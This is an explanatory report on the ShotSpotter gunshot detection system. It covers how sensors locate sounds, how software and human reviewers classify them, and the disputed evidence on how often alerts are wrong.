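# How police and courts treat automated gunshot alerts, and what this shows about human review of AI

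## What happens between a loud noise and a police dispatch?

Acoustic gunshot detection is a police technology that uses networks of outdoor microphones to detect loud, sudden sounds, estimate where they came from and notify officers when a sound appears to be gunfire. The best-known system in the United States is ShotSpotter, made by the California company SoundThinking (ShotSpotter, Inc. until 2023). Software first sorts the sounds, then a company employee (the reviewer) listens to a recording and decides, usually in under a minute, whether to send police an alert reporting gunfire at a particular place and time.

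Police departments and manufacturers say the technology brings officers to a shooting faster and more accurately than witnesses, who may never call. Critics say it also sends officers expecting gunfire to places where there was none. *Gunshot Detection*, a guide by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), sets out both positions and sides with the critics. Much of the argument is about the people who handle an alert, any of whom might catch a machine's mistake or pass it on. The alert goes from the reviewer to a dispatcher and a patrol officer, and occasionally reaches a judge and jury.

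### Origins and spread

*Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, 2021) traces the method of locating gunfire by sound to the First World War, when French, Canadian and British forces located enemy artillery by comparing the times at which its sound reached different listening posts. ShotSpotter's principal founder, Bob Showen, applied the idea to city streets, and the first sensors went up in Redwood City, California, in 1996. Company reviewers joined the process in 2011. By 2026 SoundThinking was advertising its "fifteen years of human augmented" sound data as hard for competitors to copy.

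SoundThinking's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to US securities regulators for 2024, reports contracts for the system with 177 cities and 20 universities and corporations, covering 1,076 square miles. Most of the company's revenue came from the United States, but it also had customers in South Africa, Uruguay, Brazil and the Bahamas. On SoundThinking's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), managers reported more than 170 customers and more than 1,100 square miles. The sensors usually cover only parts of a city. Sacramento, for example, had them in three-square-mile areas of its north and south and in 1.84 square miles of its east, which the City of Sacramento's *Agreement Gunfire Detection System* (2025) justified by the volume of gunfire there.

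Growth has since stalled. *SoundThinking Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (Rich, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive called ShotSpotter the more disappointing part of the quarter and blamed the end of federal pandemic money, tighter city budgets, local politics and his own sales team. Albuquerque renewed for five years, Erie returned after a lapse in funding, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had pulled out, agreed to a 90-day evaluation. WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026) reports that the council voted only 5 to 4 to renew, at a cost of $2.1 million. The city took a nine-month extension while it seeks competing bids. CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* reports that Chicago, which dropped ShotSpotter in 2024, was still revising its plan to test gunshot detection more than two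 years later.

ShotSpotter remains by far the largest gunshot detection system in policing, and nearly all the public evidence about how such alerts work in practice concerns it. Its main rival on American streets is Raven, from Flock Safety, a company better known for licence-plate cameras. *Flock’s Gunshot Detection Microphones Will Start Listening for Human Voices* (Guariglia, 2025) describes Flock's plan for its microphones to detect sounds of "human distress" as well. Raytheon's Boomerang, which US forces used in Afghanistan, detects small-arms fire and can be mounted on a vehicle.

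### From the bang to a point on the map

SoundThinking mounts its sensors on rooftops and utility poles, typically 2 to 12 per square kilometre. Each contains a microphone, a small computer and a GPS receiver that keeps its clock synchronised with the other sensors' clocks. The computer detects jumps in loudness by comparing the sound level just before and just after each instant. When it finds one, it records the arrival time, measures the first quarter-second of the sound (its power, the shape of its rise and fall, and its mix of frequencies) and transmits the results, which are used to calculate where the sound came from.

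Gunfire is one of many things that produce such a jump. In a 2024 brief to the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania on behalf of the defendant Jamar Foster, the Innocence Project, a nonprofit that works to free wrongly convicted people, also listed firecrackers, backfiring cars, popping balloons, construction noise and helicopters. The company deliberately sets the sensors to accept a wide range of sounds. Calhoun and his co-authors write that the acceptance criteria "must necessarily be broad" because buildings muffle and smear a gunshot on its way to a rooftop. The Innocence Project concludes that false alarms are built into the system. That fairly describes the sensors, but it does not establish the same about alerts, because the later steps are meant to discard most of these other sounds.

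The system next locates the noise by comparing when it reached each sensor, which works because sound travels slowly enough for the differences to be measured. The speed of sound in metres per second is roughly 20.03 × √(T + 273.15), where T is the air temperature in degrees Celsius, or 343 at 20 degrees. Nobody knows when the noise began, so the distance from its source to any one sensor is unknown, but the differences between those distances can be calculated. For example, if sensor B is 1,000 metres east of sensor A and sensor C is 1,000 metres north of A, the bang might reach B 0.893 seconds after A, and C 0.498 seconds after A. The source must then be 306 metres farther from B than from A (0.893 × 343), and 171 metres farther from C than from A.

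The points that satisfy the B condition form a curve called a hyperbola, and the points that satisfy the C condition form another. The curves cross at the estimated location, 300 metres east and 400 metres north of A. Engineers call this technique multilateration.

If a building stands between the source and C, so that the sound reaches C only by bouncing off a wall and travels an extra 100 metres, the pulse arrives 0.29 seconds late. The same arithmetic then gives a point about 63 metres from the true one, quite possibly on another street. With only three sensors, software cannot detect the error, because the curves still cross neatly. A fourth sensor would reveal the error, because different sets of three sensors would give different locations, but it would not show which pulse was bad. With five or more sensors, software can usually identify the bad pulse and drop it.

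ShotSpotter's software searches for the largest set of pulses that could have traveled in straight lines from a single source. This tends to exclude echoes, because they differ from one sensor to the next. The company has to install more sensors than the geometry alone requires, but construction work and similar noise would trigger an array that was too dense. Wind can also bend sound upward, leaving a zone upwind of the source where sensors register nothing.

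Calhoun and colleagues analysed a live-fire test of the system in Pittsburgh in December 2018, in which police fired 324 shots from three handguns at nine positions. The system detected every incident, counting each burst as one incident, and placed 96.9% of them within 25 metres of the surveyed firing position. In simulations of sparser networks, six participating sensors were enough to place about 96% within 15 metres. The height estimates were too rough to show which floor of a building a shot came from.

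All eight authors, including Showen, worked for the company and held a stake in it, but they published much of the underlying data, and the location results look credible for the test conditions. Those conditions were favorable, with a still night, bare trees, and a median of ten sensors participating per shot. The Innocence Project's brief emphasizes harder conditions, citing research in which strong wind doubled the location error. More fundamentally, every sound in the Pittsburgh test sequence was a gunshot, so the test could measure how precisely the system locates gunfire but not how often it mistakes a firecracker for a gun.

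### From a sound to an alert

A separate piece of software deals with that question. In the version that Calhoun and colleagues described in 2021, it retrieves two seconds of audio from each of the two nearest sensors and converts each clip into a mosaic of 19 small images. Some show the waveform and its frequencies, and others show which sensors took part, the time, and recent incidents nearby. An image classifier, a program that learns to sort pictures from labelled examples, scores each mosaic, and the system combines the two results in a way that minimizes missed gunfire. That choice makes sense if the worst outcome is a victim whom nobody finds, but it also lets more doubtful sounds through.

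The mosaic includes time and recent history, so the score may depend on more than the sound. The same bang could in principle score differently on a block with several recent incidents than on a quiet one. Whether this helps depends on whether those incidents were gunfire.

The company's human reviewers supplied the labels used to train the software. Calhoun and colleagues acknowledge that "the vast majority" of cases had no ground truth, meaning independent evidence of what made the sound, such as a shell casing or a video, and that they expected some labels to be wrong. The Innocence Project suggests that much of the training data could be mislabelled, but the published material does not show how much of it is. A classifier trained on reviewers' judgments can also learn their mistakes, so later agreement between the software and a reviewer is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent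 sources.

If the sound passes, a reviewer listens and makes the final decision. An approved alert goes to the police dispatch system, to officers' mobile devices, or to both. It gives a time, a location on a map and a number of rounds. Even the number of rounds is an estimate. At one of the nine Pittsburgh positions, a playing field at the head of a valley, the live system detected every incident but registered only 33 of the 36 shots.

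Multilateration can locate a gunshot but cannot identify the shooter, so an alert contains no name and no description of a person or car. The sound also cannot show whether someone fired in an attack, in self-defence or into the air on New Year's Eve. If a firecracker is misclassified as a gunshot, the map still shows a precise point, which may be the firecracker's correct location.

### Why a good classifier can still produce many wrong alerts

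A false positive is an alert for a sound that was not gunfire. Precision, the share of alerts that gunfire caused, is easy to confuse with the share of sounds that a system classifies correctly, but the two can differ greatly when gunshots are rare among loud noises.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 loud noises are gunshots. The system, including its human reviewer, catches 95% of the gunshots and wrongly passes 2% of the other 980 noises. It sends 19 correct alerts and about 20 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 19 out of 39, or 49%, even though it handled nearly 98% of the 1,000 noises correctly.

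With *p* for the share of noises that are gunshots, *s* for the share of gunshots caught and *f* for the share of other noises wrongly passed, the general formula is:

precision = *sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Precision depends mostly on *p*, the share of noises that are gunshots, which neither the engineers nor the reviewer control. With the same system, precision would rise to 84% in a district where 100 of the 1,000 noises are gunshots and fall to 19% where only 5 are. A figure from one city or month may therefore not apply to another. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic, and the measured rates are much disputed.

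Errors are hard to measure because even in the field, there is usually no way to know for certain whether someone fired a gun. Cities commonly divide alerts into confirmed and unconfirmed. The exact rule varies, but an alert generally counts as confirmed if police found evidence of gunfire, such as casings, a victim or a witness, and as unconfirmed if they didn't. An unconfirmed alert may still have been a real gunshot, since a revolver keeps its casings, and people pick casings up or leave before officers arrive. But the lack of evidence is no reason to presume that someone fired a gun.

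### Who handles an alert, and what each person can know

The reviewer has the recording and the software's output but cannot see the street. Because the source of a sound is so rarely confirmed, the reviewer will often never learn what it was.

The dispatcher receives the reviewer's conclusion and can compare it with emergency calls from the same block, but often there are none. SoundThinking's annual report cites a 2016 Brookings report suggesting that residents do not report about 80% of the gunshots the system detects, and the company treats this as a reason to buy the system. It may well be one, since many people who hear gunfire do not call. But the dispatcher cannot tell from a lack of calls whether a shooting went unreported or the system mistook a firecracker for a gunshot. Even a call reporting a shooting could come from a neighbour who made the same mistake.

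The patrol officer is usually the first person in the chain who can look for physical evidence, but arrives after the event, when whoever made the noise may be gone and uninvolved people may be walking past. If the officer briefly detains someone there without making an arrest, this is an investigatory stop, also called a Terry stop after the 1968 US Supreme Court case *Terry v. Ohio*. Such a stop requires reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts suggesting that the particular person stopped is involved in a crime. The alert provides only a place and a time, so the facts connecting that person to the noise must come from another source.

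Any judge who reviews the stop works from testimony and documents long afterwards, and must consider what the police knew when they acted. By then, some of the original audio no longer exists. In the system that Calhoun and colleagues describe, the sensors discard the full-quality audio after processing and keep a reduced copy for 30 hours. If investigators ask within a day, the company can retrieve eight seconds of that copy from each sensor involved. It uses them for a forensic report, which is a more detailed analysis prepared later for investigators or a court. Jurors may hear this audio and an expert's explanation of it. Unless someone found a casing or a camera recorded the shot, they have no more direct knowledge of what made the noise than the reviewer had.

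## What does the human reviewer add to the algorithm's verdict?

ShotSpotter's software classifies a sound before an employee reviews it. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, the reviewer has under 60 seconds to "confirm or change the machine classification". Rejecting a sound that the software labelled gunfire may prevent a false alert, but it risks ignoring a real shooting. If the reviewer instead changes a label from firecracker to gunfire, the alert may save a victim nobody called about, but it may also be a false alert that the software alone would not have sent.

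Reviewers can dismiss sounds the software flags as possible gunfire or relabel other sounds as gunfire, but the company's descriptions mostly cover dismissals. In a report template from SoundThinking (2023), the software forwards "possible gunfire" to the review centre, where an operator classifies it as gunfire or dismisses it. In the Chicago murder case against Michael Williams, the software had labelled the noise a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer quickly relabelled it a gunshot.

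SoundThinking has pointed to its human reviewers when defending the system. Paul Greene, an employee who often testifies about it, told a court in 2013 that reviewers were needed because the system sometimes gave false positives and "doesn't have an ear to listen". In Campus Safety Magazine's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question*, chief executive Ralph Clark answers critics by saying that "expert human reviewers — not some mysterious, secret algorithm" decide which alerts go to police.

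### Instructions for a one-minute decision

Most of what outsiders know about how reviewers decide comes from a 19-page operations document marked confidential. David Valdez, a former police officer who supervised one of the company's review centres, wrote it in 2021. The company argued in court for more than a year that the document was a trade secret, but it became public in late 2022 through the Williams case. Most of the public detail about it comes from the Associated Press article *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech* (2023).

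Valdez told reviewers to consider whether a sound has the cadence of gunfire, whether its waveform looks like "a sideways Christmas tree", and whether there is "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind". The comptroller's auditors say reviewers also look at how many sensors detected the sound, how the pulses line up and which direction the sound came from.

A waveform plots the swings of a sound above and below a centre line, so a bang that starts at full strength and then fades produces the Christmas tree shape, with a wide base that tapers to a point. This is a sensible thing to look for in a gunshot, but firecrackers and nail guns also start sharply and fade quickly. Cadence may help to distinguish a string of firecrackers from someone repeatedly pulling a trigger, but it doesn't help with a single bang.

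Unlike the other criteria, certainty describes the reviewer rather than the sound. Two reviewers could hear the same clip and be certain of opposite things. Their certainty is useful only if reviewers who feel sure are usually right, and only testing them can show whether they are.

Valdez also wrote that the audio sometimes sounds so much like gunfire that it "may override all other characteristics". A reviewer convinced by the recording can therefore approve an alert even if the waveform has the wrong shape. Robert Maher, a gunshot acoustics specialist at Montana State University, read the document for the Associated Press and was wary of relying on the ear. He said some recordings are obvious, but others are "just a ping, ping, ping", and "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot".

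Until June 2022, reviewers could also consider whether the algorithm had "high confidence" that a sound was gunfire. The company then stopped showing them this rating, saying it wanted them to prioritize features that correlate better with accurate review. The change probably makes their judgment more independent, since they can't defer to a score they don't see. But they also can't tell when they are about to overrule a score as high as the 98% in the Williams case. The auditors' 2024 description of the job suggests that reviewers still learn which label the software chose, but not how confident it was.

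### How often reviewers overrule the software

In 2021 the company told the Associated Press that its reviewers agreed with the machine more than 90% of the time, and that it had invested in them "for the 10% of the time where they disagree". The company published 291,726 alerts that year. It did not answer when reporters later asked whether the ratio still held.

Max (2023), in *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, reports a very different figure. Over eleven months of 2021, reviewers affirmed 43,060 of the algorithm's gunfire classifications in Chicago and rejected 648,332, or 94%. Brendan Max heads the forensic science division of the Cook County Public Defender's office, so he opposes this evidence in court, but by his account the numbers come from a letter that Gary Bunyard, a SoundThinking executive, sent to Chicago council members in February 2022.

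The two figures are compatible only if they measure different things. If 648,332 rejections were 10% of the decisions in Chicago, the company would have classified about 6.5 million sounds there in eleven months. Most of these would presumably be sounds that the software labelled harmless and nobody relabelled. Another possibility is that Bunyard counted every sound the software located, including many it had already labelled as fireworks. The company has not published enough information to resolve this.

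The auditors in New York also found that reviewers dismiss most of the sounds the sensors pick up. If the Chicago figures are right, reviewers there did most of the sorting, and did it quickly, since the 691,392 sounds from that city averaged one every 42 seconds, day and night.

At that volume, even a small error rate can produce many false alerts. If the reviewers' rejections were all correct but they wrongly passed 1% of the sounds that were not gunfire, about 6,500 of the 43,060 alerts, or 15%, would have been false. If they wrongly passed 3%, about 20,000 would have been false, or nearly half. No one has published a measurement of the reviewers' actual error rate.

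The same figures are also the best argument for having reviewers. Without reviewers, and with the software set as it was, Chicago police might have received 691,392 alerts instead of 43,060. Even a mediocre reviewer could improve on that. A fairer comparison would be with software tuned to work without reviewers, but the company has not published that comparison.

### How "probable gunfire" becomes gunfire

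The software might score a hard-to-classify sound as 60% likely to be gunfire and forward it to the review centre as "possible gunfire", the same description it would give a sound that scored 99%. The reviewer, who no longer sees the score, listens to the clip and ends up perhaps 70% sure it was gunfire.

The company once had a label for such cases, "probable gunfire". The ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, likewise describes reviewers deciding whether a sound was definitely, possibly or not gunfire in its account of Boston police records from 2020 to 2022. But the New York Police Department (NYPD) asked the company to send it only definite classifications, not alerts marked "probable". Valdez passed this request on to reviewers under the title "Adopting a New York State of Mind". He wrote that the practice "trains the reviewer to be decisive and accurate" and was meant to remove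 doubtful alerts. A reviewer who is 70% sure must therefore either call the sound gunfire or dismiss it.

If the reviewer approves the alert, it appears on a screen at NYPD Operations. According to the NYPD's *ShotSpotter* (2026), the department's published policy on the system, someone there notifies the communications section. Staff in that section create a dispatch event by hand, and a radio dispatcher assigns it to a patrol unit. The alert can include the number of shots and whether the shooter was moving. No step in the policy passes on the software's 60% or the reviewer's 70%, so the officer cannot tell this alert from one that raised no doubts.

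The NYPD's policy describes the alerts inconsistently. It calls them "possible gunfire", which is accurate, but also mentions "confirmed gunfire event data" that authorised staff can look up. Here "confirmed" seems to mean only that a reviewer approved the alert, not that police found evidence of gunfire.

There are reasons to want a yes-or-no answer. Officers have to decide whether to go, and some might not hurry to a "probable" shooting that had a victim. If reviewers respond to the rule by dismissing the sounds they doubt, police will also get fewer false alerts, which was Valdez's stated aim. But several experts told the Associated Press they feared that pressure to be quick and decisive would push reviewers toward classifying doubtful sounds as gunfire. "You're not giving your humans much time," said Geoffrey Morrison, a British specialist in forensic voice recognition.

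What a reviewer ought to do with a doubtful sound depends on how bad each mistake is. If *F* is the cost of a false alert and *M* the cost of missing a real shooting, it makes sense to send an alert whenever the probability of gunfire is greater than:

*F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If missing a shooting is nine times as bad as sending officers to a firecracker, the threshold for sending an alert is a 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, chance of gunfire. A city could reasonably choose a threshold that low, and the "100% certainty" in Valdez's criteria would then be far too strict. But officers would need to know that most alerts near the threshold would be false.

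New York's contract gives the company a reason to send doubtful alerts. The company's performance score is the number of published alerts divided by the sum of published alerts, shootings the system missed and shootings it detected but wrongly dismissed. A false alert raises the score because it counts as a published alert. In Manhattan in March 2022, for example, the company published 107 alerts, missed 11 shootings and wrongly dismissed 4, for a score of 88%, just under the 90% target. Another 28 alerts for firecrackers would have raised the score to 90%. If the company misses the target in two months of a quarter, it loses two weeks' fees for the borough.

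None of this shows that reviewers approve doubtful sounds to protect the score. The company also has a reason to avoid false alerts, because some police departments have dropped the system over them. Still, SoundThinking (2024) described the target as "a 90% accuracy rate" in its reply to the comptroller, even though a system could meet it no matter how often it sent police to firecrackers.

### Who the reviewers are

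Greene testified in 2013 that the company likes to hire former soldiers and police officers who know firearms, and also musicians, who "tend to have a more developed ear". Trainees listen to hundreds of recordings of gunfire and visit rifle ranges. But the company's job advertisements that Max quotes asked for "excellent customer service skills", a "can do attitude" and at least a year of professional experience, "preferably in a call center". According to court testimony from 2017, trainees were mentored on the job for two to six weeks.

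SoundThinking has since described a longer programme. According to its website, reviewers complete a two-month certification that requires them each to "detect gunfire with 99% accuracy", and the company monitors their performance and retrains them when needed. Its advertisement for a senior manager of the review centre, online in March 2025, mentions a "ShotSpotter Academy" for new employees. The manager must sometimes fill in as a reviewer, but the listed qualifications are mostly about running teams under pressure. Experience in law enforcement or emergency response "would be a plus", and knowledge of acoustics is not required.

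Max contrasts this with fingerprint examiners, who need a bachelor's degree that includes science coursework and one to two years of training. The contrast matters most when a reviewer's classification is presented to a jury. For a warning that tells police where to look, a degree may matter much less, and a musician with six weeks of training might be very good at the job. Either way, credentials are a poor substitute for measuring how often reviewers are right. Max cites a presidential council of scientific advisers that reached the same conclusion in 2016 about forensic methods that depend on human judgment. Fingerprint examiners had degrees and training, and for years they told juries there was virtually no chance of error. It took large studies with prints of known origin to show that they made mistakes and often disagreed with one another.

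### The missing test

A test of ShotSpotter's reviewers would not be hard to design. Researchers would set off gunshots, firecrackers and other bangs on real streets, record them through the company's sensors, and play the clips to reviewers without telling them which was which. They would count the gunshots reviewers missed and, separately, the other sounds reviewers called gunfire. To check consistency, they would play some clips twice to the same reviewer and some to several reviewers. To find out what the reviewers add, they would also have to score the software alone, the reviewers alone and the two together.

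SoundThinking has never published such a test, according to the Innocence Project's 2024 brief. In an Illinois case, *People v. Jones*, the company objected to handing over even anonymised records of its employees' training and proficiency. The Cook County Public Defender's office says that when it subpoenaed the company's guidelines, manuals and scientific protocols, it received only the 19-page document. The company acknowledges that it has other training materials but considers them trade secrets.

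The live-fire trials do not show what reviewers add either. The 1997 and 2006 trials took place before the company had reviewers. The 2018 Pittsburgh test used only gunshots, so a reviewer who approved everything would have made no mistakes. Max also cites a November 2021 Chicago council hearing where Clark acknowledged that the company did not run validation tests on the systems it had installed in cities. Clark said the company's long experience made them unnecessary.

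SoundThinking requires trainees to reach 99% accuracy on a certification test, but the figure is hard to judge because the company does not say how many sounds the test includes, how many are gunshots, or how it determined what made each sound. If "99% accuracy" means catching 99 of every 100 gunshots, a trainee could pass by calling every sound gunfire. If the correct answers came from earlier reviewers, a trainee may only have learned to agree with them.

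Field records show that the system both sends false alerts and dismisses real shootings, but not how often reviewers are to blame. The ACLU of Massachusetts went through more than 1,300 police reports from Boston and found that more than one alert in ten was for fireworks. All of those alerts had passed human review. The group was campaigning to end the city's contract, and the responding officers could not always know what had made a sound, but they are unlikely to have been wrong about most of the fireworks. The comptroller's figures for Manhattan in 2022 include 1,518 published alerts and 57 shootings that the system picked up but wrongly dismissed. The auditors do not separate the reviewers' mistakes from the software's, and the 57 include only those shootings that police learned about some other way.

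Morrison has a particular reason to doubt human listeners. In a 2022 study in *Forensic Science International*, he and six other researchers compared people with a voice-recognition system at identifying speakers. Every listener did worse than the system, and the researchers argued that courts should avoid relying on human listeners whenever possible. But recognising a speaker is a different task from telling a gunshot from a firecracker, and ShotSpotter's reviewers have had at least some training for theirs. The result is a good reason to test the reviewers, but it does not predict how they would do. Asked whether ShotSpotter's software and reviewer together would beat the software alone, Morrison said "I don't know" and that the company should do the validation to find out.

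Tom Chittum, the company's vice president of analytics and forensic services, told the Associated Press that data from millions of reviewed incidents prove that "human review adds value, accuracy and consistency". Such data could show consistency if the company compared reviewers' decisions on the same clips, but they cannot show accuracy without independent evidence of which sounds were gunshots. Chittum also cited a 97% accuracy rate for the system as a whole. Even if that figure is right, it does not show whether the reviewers raised or lowered it.

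In 2026, SoundThinking was still telling customers that trained reviewers assess every machine-flagged event before an alert reaches an officer. Under the NYPD's February 2026 policy, human analysts review all incident data. The department's draft of the policy had stated that ShotSpotter did not use artificial intelligence or machine learning, but the department removed the statement after members of the public objected that these terms have no standard definition.

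A month later, on SoundThinking's earnings call, Clark told investors that "our models detect, validate and publish" signals, including gunshots. He was describing several of the company's products, so the remark is not evidence that the company has dropped its reviewers. But in his earlier reply to critics, he had said that people make the decision he now attributed to the software.

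## How often is a gunshot alert wrong?

Nobody has published a direct measurement of ShotSpotter's precision, the share of its alerts that gunfire caused. Rough estimates from New York and from Durham, North Carolina, put it between a quarter and two-thirds, but they depend heavily on how often real gunfire leaves evidence. SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, says the system is 97% accurate. This is probably too high, because the company counts an alert as correct unless a customer reports an error. New York police found evidence of gunfire after only about 17% of alerts between 2015 and 2024, but the system's precision there was probably higher because some real gunfire leaves nothing for officers to find.

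### What police find when they arrive

The Chicago Office of Inspector General examined all 50,176 alerts that dispatchers sent to Chicago police between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers enter a code for the outcome of a response, and 4,556 of the codes indicated evidence of a gun-related crime. The inspector general reported this as 9.1% of responses, but that figure includes 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome. Without them, the share is 10.9%.

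Critics often overlook that the outcomes of some alerts were never recorded. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) wrote that police found no evidence of a gun crime after 45,620 of the Chicago alerts, but that total includes the 8,346 with no recorded outcome. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, had earlier examined Chicago dispatch records from July 2019 to April 2021 and found no gun-related crime after 89% of alerts. A one-page briefing from the University of Michigan (2026) still relies on that figure.

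The New York City Comptroller's auditors used a looser rule. They counted an alert as confirmed if police recovered a gun, ballistic evidence or video, found a victim or eyewitness, or made an arrest on the spot, or if someone called 911 to report a shooting. The auditors started with July 2022, which had the lowest contract score of that fiscal year, and September 2022, the latest month then available. Police had confirmed 20% of alerts in July and 17% in September. The auditors then added January to June 2023, when police confirmed between 8% and 13% of alerts each month.

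The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024) reports 7,262 unconfirmed alerts across the eight months. The auditors did not choose the months at random, and they cautioned against projecting the results onto other periods. But a much longer record shows a similar result. Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents people accused of crimes, obtained the NYPD's tracking spreadsheet through a public-records request. Its 2024 report found that police had confirmed 16.57% of 75,266 alerts between March 2015 and August 2024. As in the audit, a 911 call could confirm an alert.

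For June 2023, the Comptroller's auditors also separated unconfirmed alerts from those police found to be wrong. Of 940 alerts that month, police confirmed 122 (13%) and could not confirm 771 (82%). They classed the other 47 (5%) as unfounded, meaning they attributed the noise to something else, such as firecrackers.

In Boston, the ACLU of Massachusetts found that almost 70% of alerts in its 2020–2022 sample turned up no evidence of gunfire. Police traced 16% of the alerts to common city sounds, including fireworks, balloons, garbage trucks and construction. Fireworks alone accounted for more than a tenth of all alerts in the sample.

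Durham tried ShotSpotter in a three-square-mile area for a year from December 2022. In the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham’s ShotSpotter Installation*, Philip Cook and Adam Soliman compared its alerts with 911 calls. The Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor's *Overview of Municipal Evaluations on Gunshot Detection Systems* (2024) gives their results as percentages, which work out at roughly these numbers:

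| How police heard about it | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter only | 825 | 73 | 9% |
| ShotSpotter and 911 | 217 | 96 | 44% |
| 911 only | 405 | 113 | 28% |

Police confirmed about 16% of all ShotSpotter alerts (169 of 1,042) and about 34% of all incidents reported to 911 (209 of 622). The rate for 911 reports was higher perhaps partly because people are more likely to call about a long burst of shots or a wounded person, and those incidents also leave more evidence.

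The most recent of these evaluations, *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025), covers the first 18 months of alerts in Fayetteville, also in North Carolina, from September 2023 to March 2025. After most alerts, officers could not confirm gunfire or any other crime. The police kept a "Ground Truth Tracking Workbook" of 975 entries, with fields for casings, victims and arrests but none for whether officers had confirmed gunfire. The researchers concluded that they could not assess the system's accuracy.

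The researchers did find that alerts without a matching 911 call produced less evidence. Many of these alerts were for only a few rounds or were labeled "probable gunfire". They suggested giving lower priority to single-shot alerts without a matching call.

### Why an unconfirmed alert may still be right

SoundThinking and the NYPD both object to judging the system by its confirmation rate. In its 2024 letter to the comptroller, SoundThinking pointed out that casings can stay in the car when someone fires from one, and that shooters have a reason to pick up casings because police can link them through a national database. Wounded people leave, witnesses refuse to talk, and officers who arrive at night may be unable to get footage from private cameras. The NYPD told the auditors that later investigation may confirm an alert, but the department does not record when this happens.

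These are good reasons to expect that some unconfirmed alerts are real. The company also linked to recordings of five unconfirmed New York alerts and said that even an untrained listener could tell they were gunshots. They may well be, but the company chose those five from thousands, and part of the dispute is whether people can reliably identify gunfire by ear.

According to the Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor's summary, SoundThinking argued in its reply to the Chicago inspector general that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire. By that reasoning, every alert would be evidence that it was correct, even one set off by a firecracker.

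Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago*, which ShotSpotter commissioned, makes a better case. It explains that Chicago's outcome codes record only what the first officers found. Nobody updates them if a wounded person later turns up at a hospital or a resident finds a bullet hole the next morning. The median response that ended without a crime report took 12 minutes, including the drive.

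Edgeworth then looked at 3,860 calls to 911 reporting that someone had been shot. Of these, 1,899 (49%) ended with a code for a gun-related event. Some callers must have been mistaken, but it is hard to believe that half were, so the codes probably miss many real shootings.

Some critics have treated unconfirmed alerts as if police had shown them to be false. In February 2025, Brad Lander, then the New York City comptroller, refused on procedural grounds to register the NYPD's contract renewal. He said in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) that the system sent police to "car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time". His own auditors had found that 82% of the June 2023 alerts were unconfirmed and that police classed only 5% as unfounded. Brooklyn Defender Services also treated unconfirmed alerts as false when it described New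 York's alerts as "largely false".

The June 2023 figures imply that between 13% and 95% of that month's alerts were gunfire, depending on whether none or all of the unconfirmed alerts were. Boston's records give a range of about 30% to 84%. Both ranges assume that officers were right about the alerts they classified.

Alerts around holidays give some indication of where the true error rate falls within those ranges. In New York, the number of alerts rose by 200% to 250% around the Fourth of July and by 175% to 375% around New Year's Eve, and the share that police confirmed fell, as it would if the system mistook fireworks for gunshots. People also fire guns into the air on those nights, and busy officers may search less carefully, so the pattern does not prove that the extra alerts were false, but many of them probably were.

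### Where the 97% comes from

The 97% figure is based on complaints from police departments, and any alert that nobody complains about counts as correct. When a department thinks ShotSpotter has made a mistake, it can tell the company, whose staff investigate and decide whether the department is right. Mistakes include false alerts, missed shootings, shootings wrongly dismissed, and shootings placed more than 25 metres from their true location.

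SoundThinking paid for Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which checked this record-keeping. The consultants obtained the company's lists of alerts and complaints, compared them with scorecards it had sent to customers, and recalculated the accuracy rate. For 2022, they counted 270,367 alerts and calculated an accuracy rate of 97.63%. Customers had reported 0.36% of the alerts as false, and the company had agreed. The audit supports the company's arithmetic, but the consultants did not investigate what had made any of the sounds.

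SoundThinking also advertises a false positive rate of 0.5%, by which it means the share of alerts that were false. Statisticians normally use that term for the share of harmless sounds that a system wrongly flags. The company is in effect claiming a precision of 99.5%. The 97% figure is lower because its errors also include missed shootings and wrong locations.

The trouble is that customers can report only the false alerts they recognise. If *e* is the share of alerts that are false and *u* is the share of false alerts that customers report, then:

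reported false alerts, as a share of all alerts = *e* × *u*

A reported share of 0.36% could mean that 0.36% of alerts were false and customers reported every one, that 3.6% were false and customers reported one in ten, or that 36% were false and customers reported one in a hundred. The audit does not show which is correct.

Customers probably report few of the errors. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in support of Jamar Foster in Pennsylvania, points out that officers who find an empty street usually cannot tell what made the noise, so they have no error to report. Chicago police reported no false positives among more than 20,000 alerts in the first half of 2021. The ACLU compares judging accuracy by these reports to calling a radar gun 100% accurate unless officers tell the manufacturer they stopped drivers who were under the speed limit.

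Boston's records support the same conclusion. Police there traced 16% of alerts to other sounds, which is more than 40 times the national rate in the Edgeworth audit, and the two periods overlap. Boston may have had an unusually bad system, but it is more likely that police departments record many false alerts in their own reports without telling the company.

SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), a rebuttal to a police-reform group, argues that customers have a financial reason to report mistakes, because their fees fall if accuracy drops below 90%. That may encourage them to report obvious errors, but an officer who doesn't know what the noise was can't tell whether the alert was wrong. The company also says that departments normally notify it of errors "rather than confirm ShotSpotter alerts".

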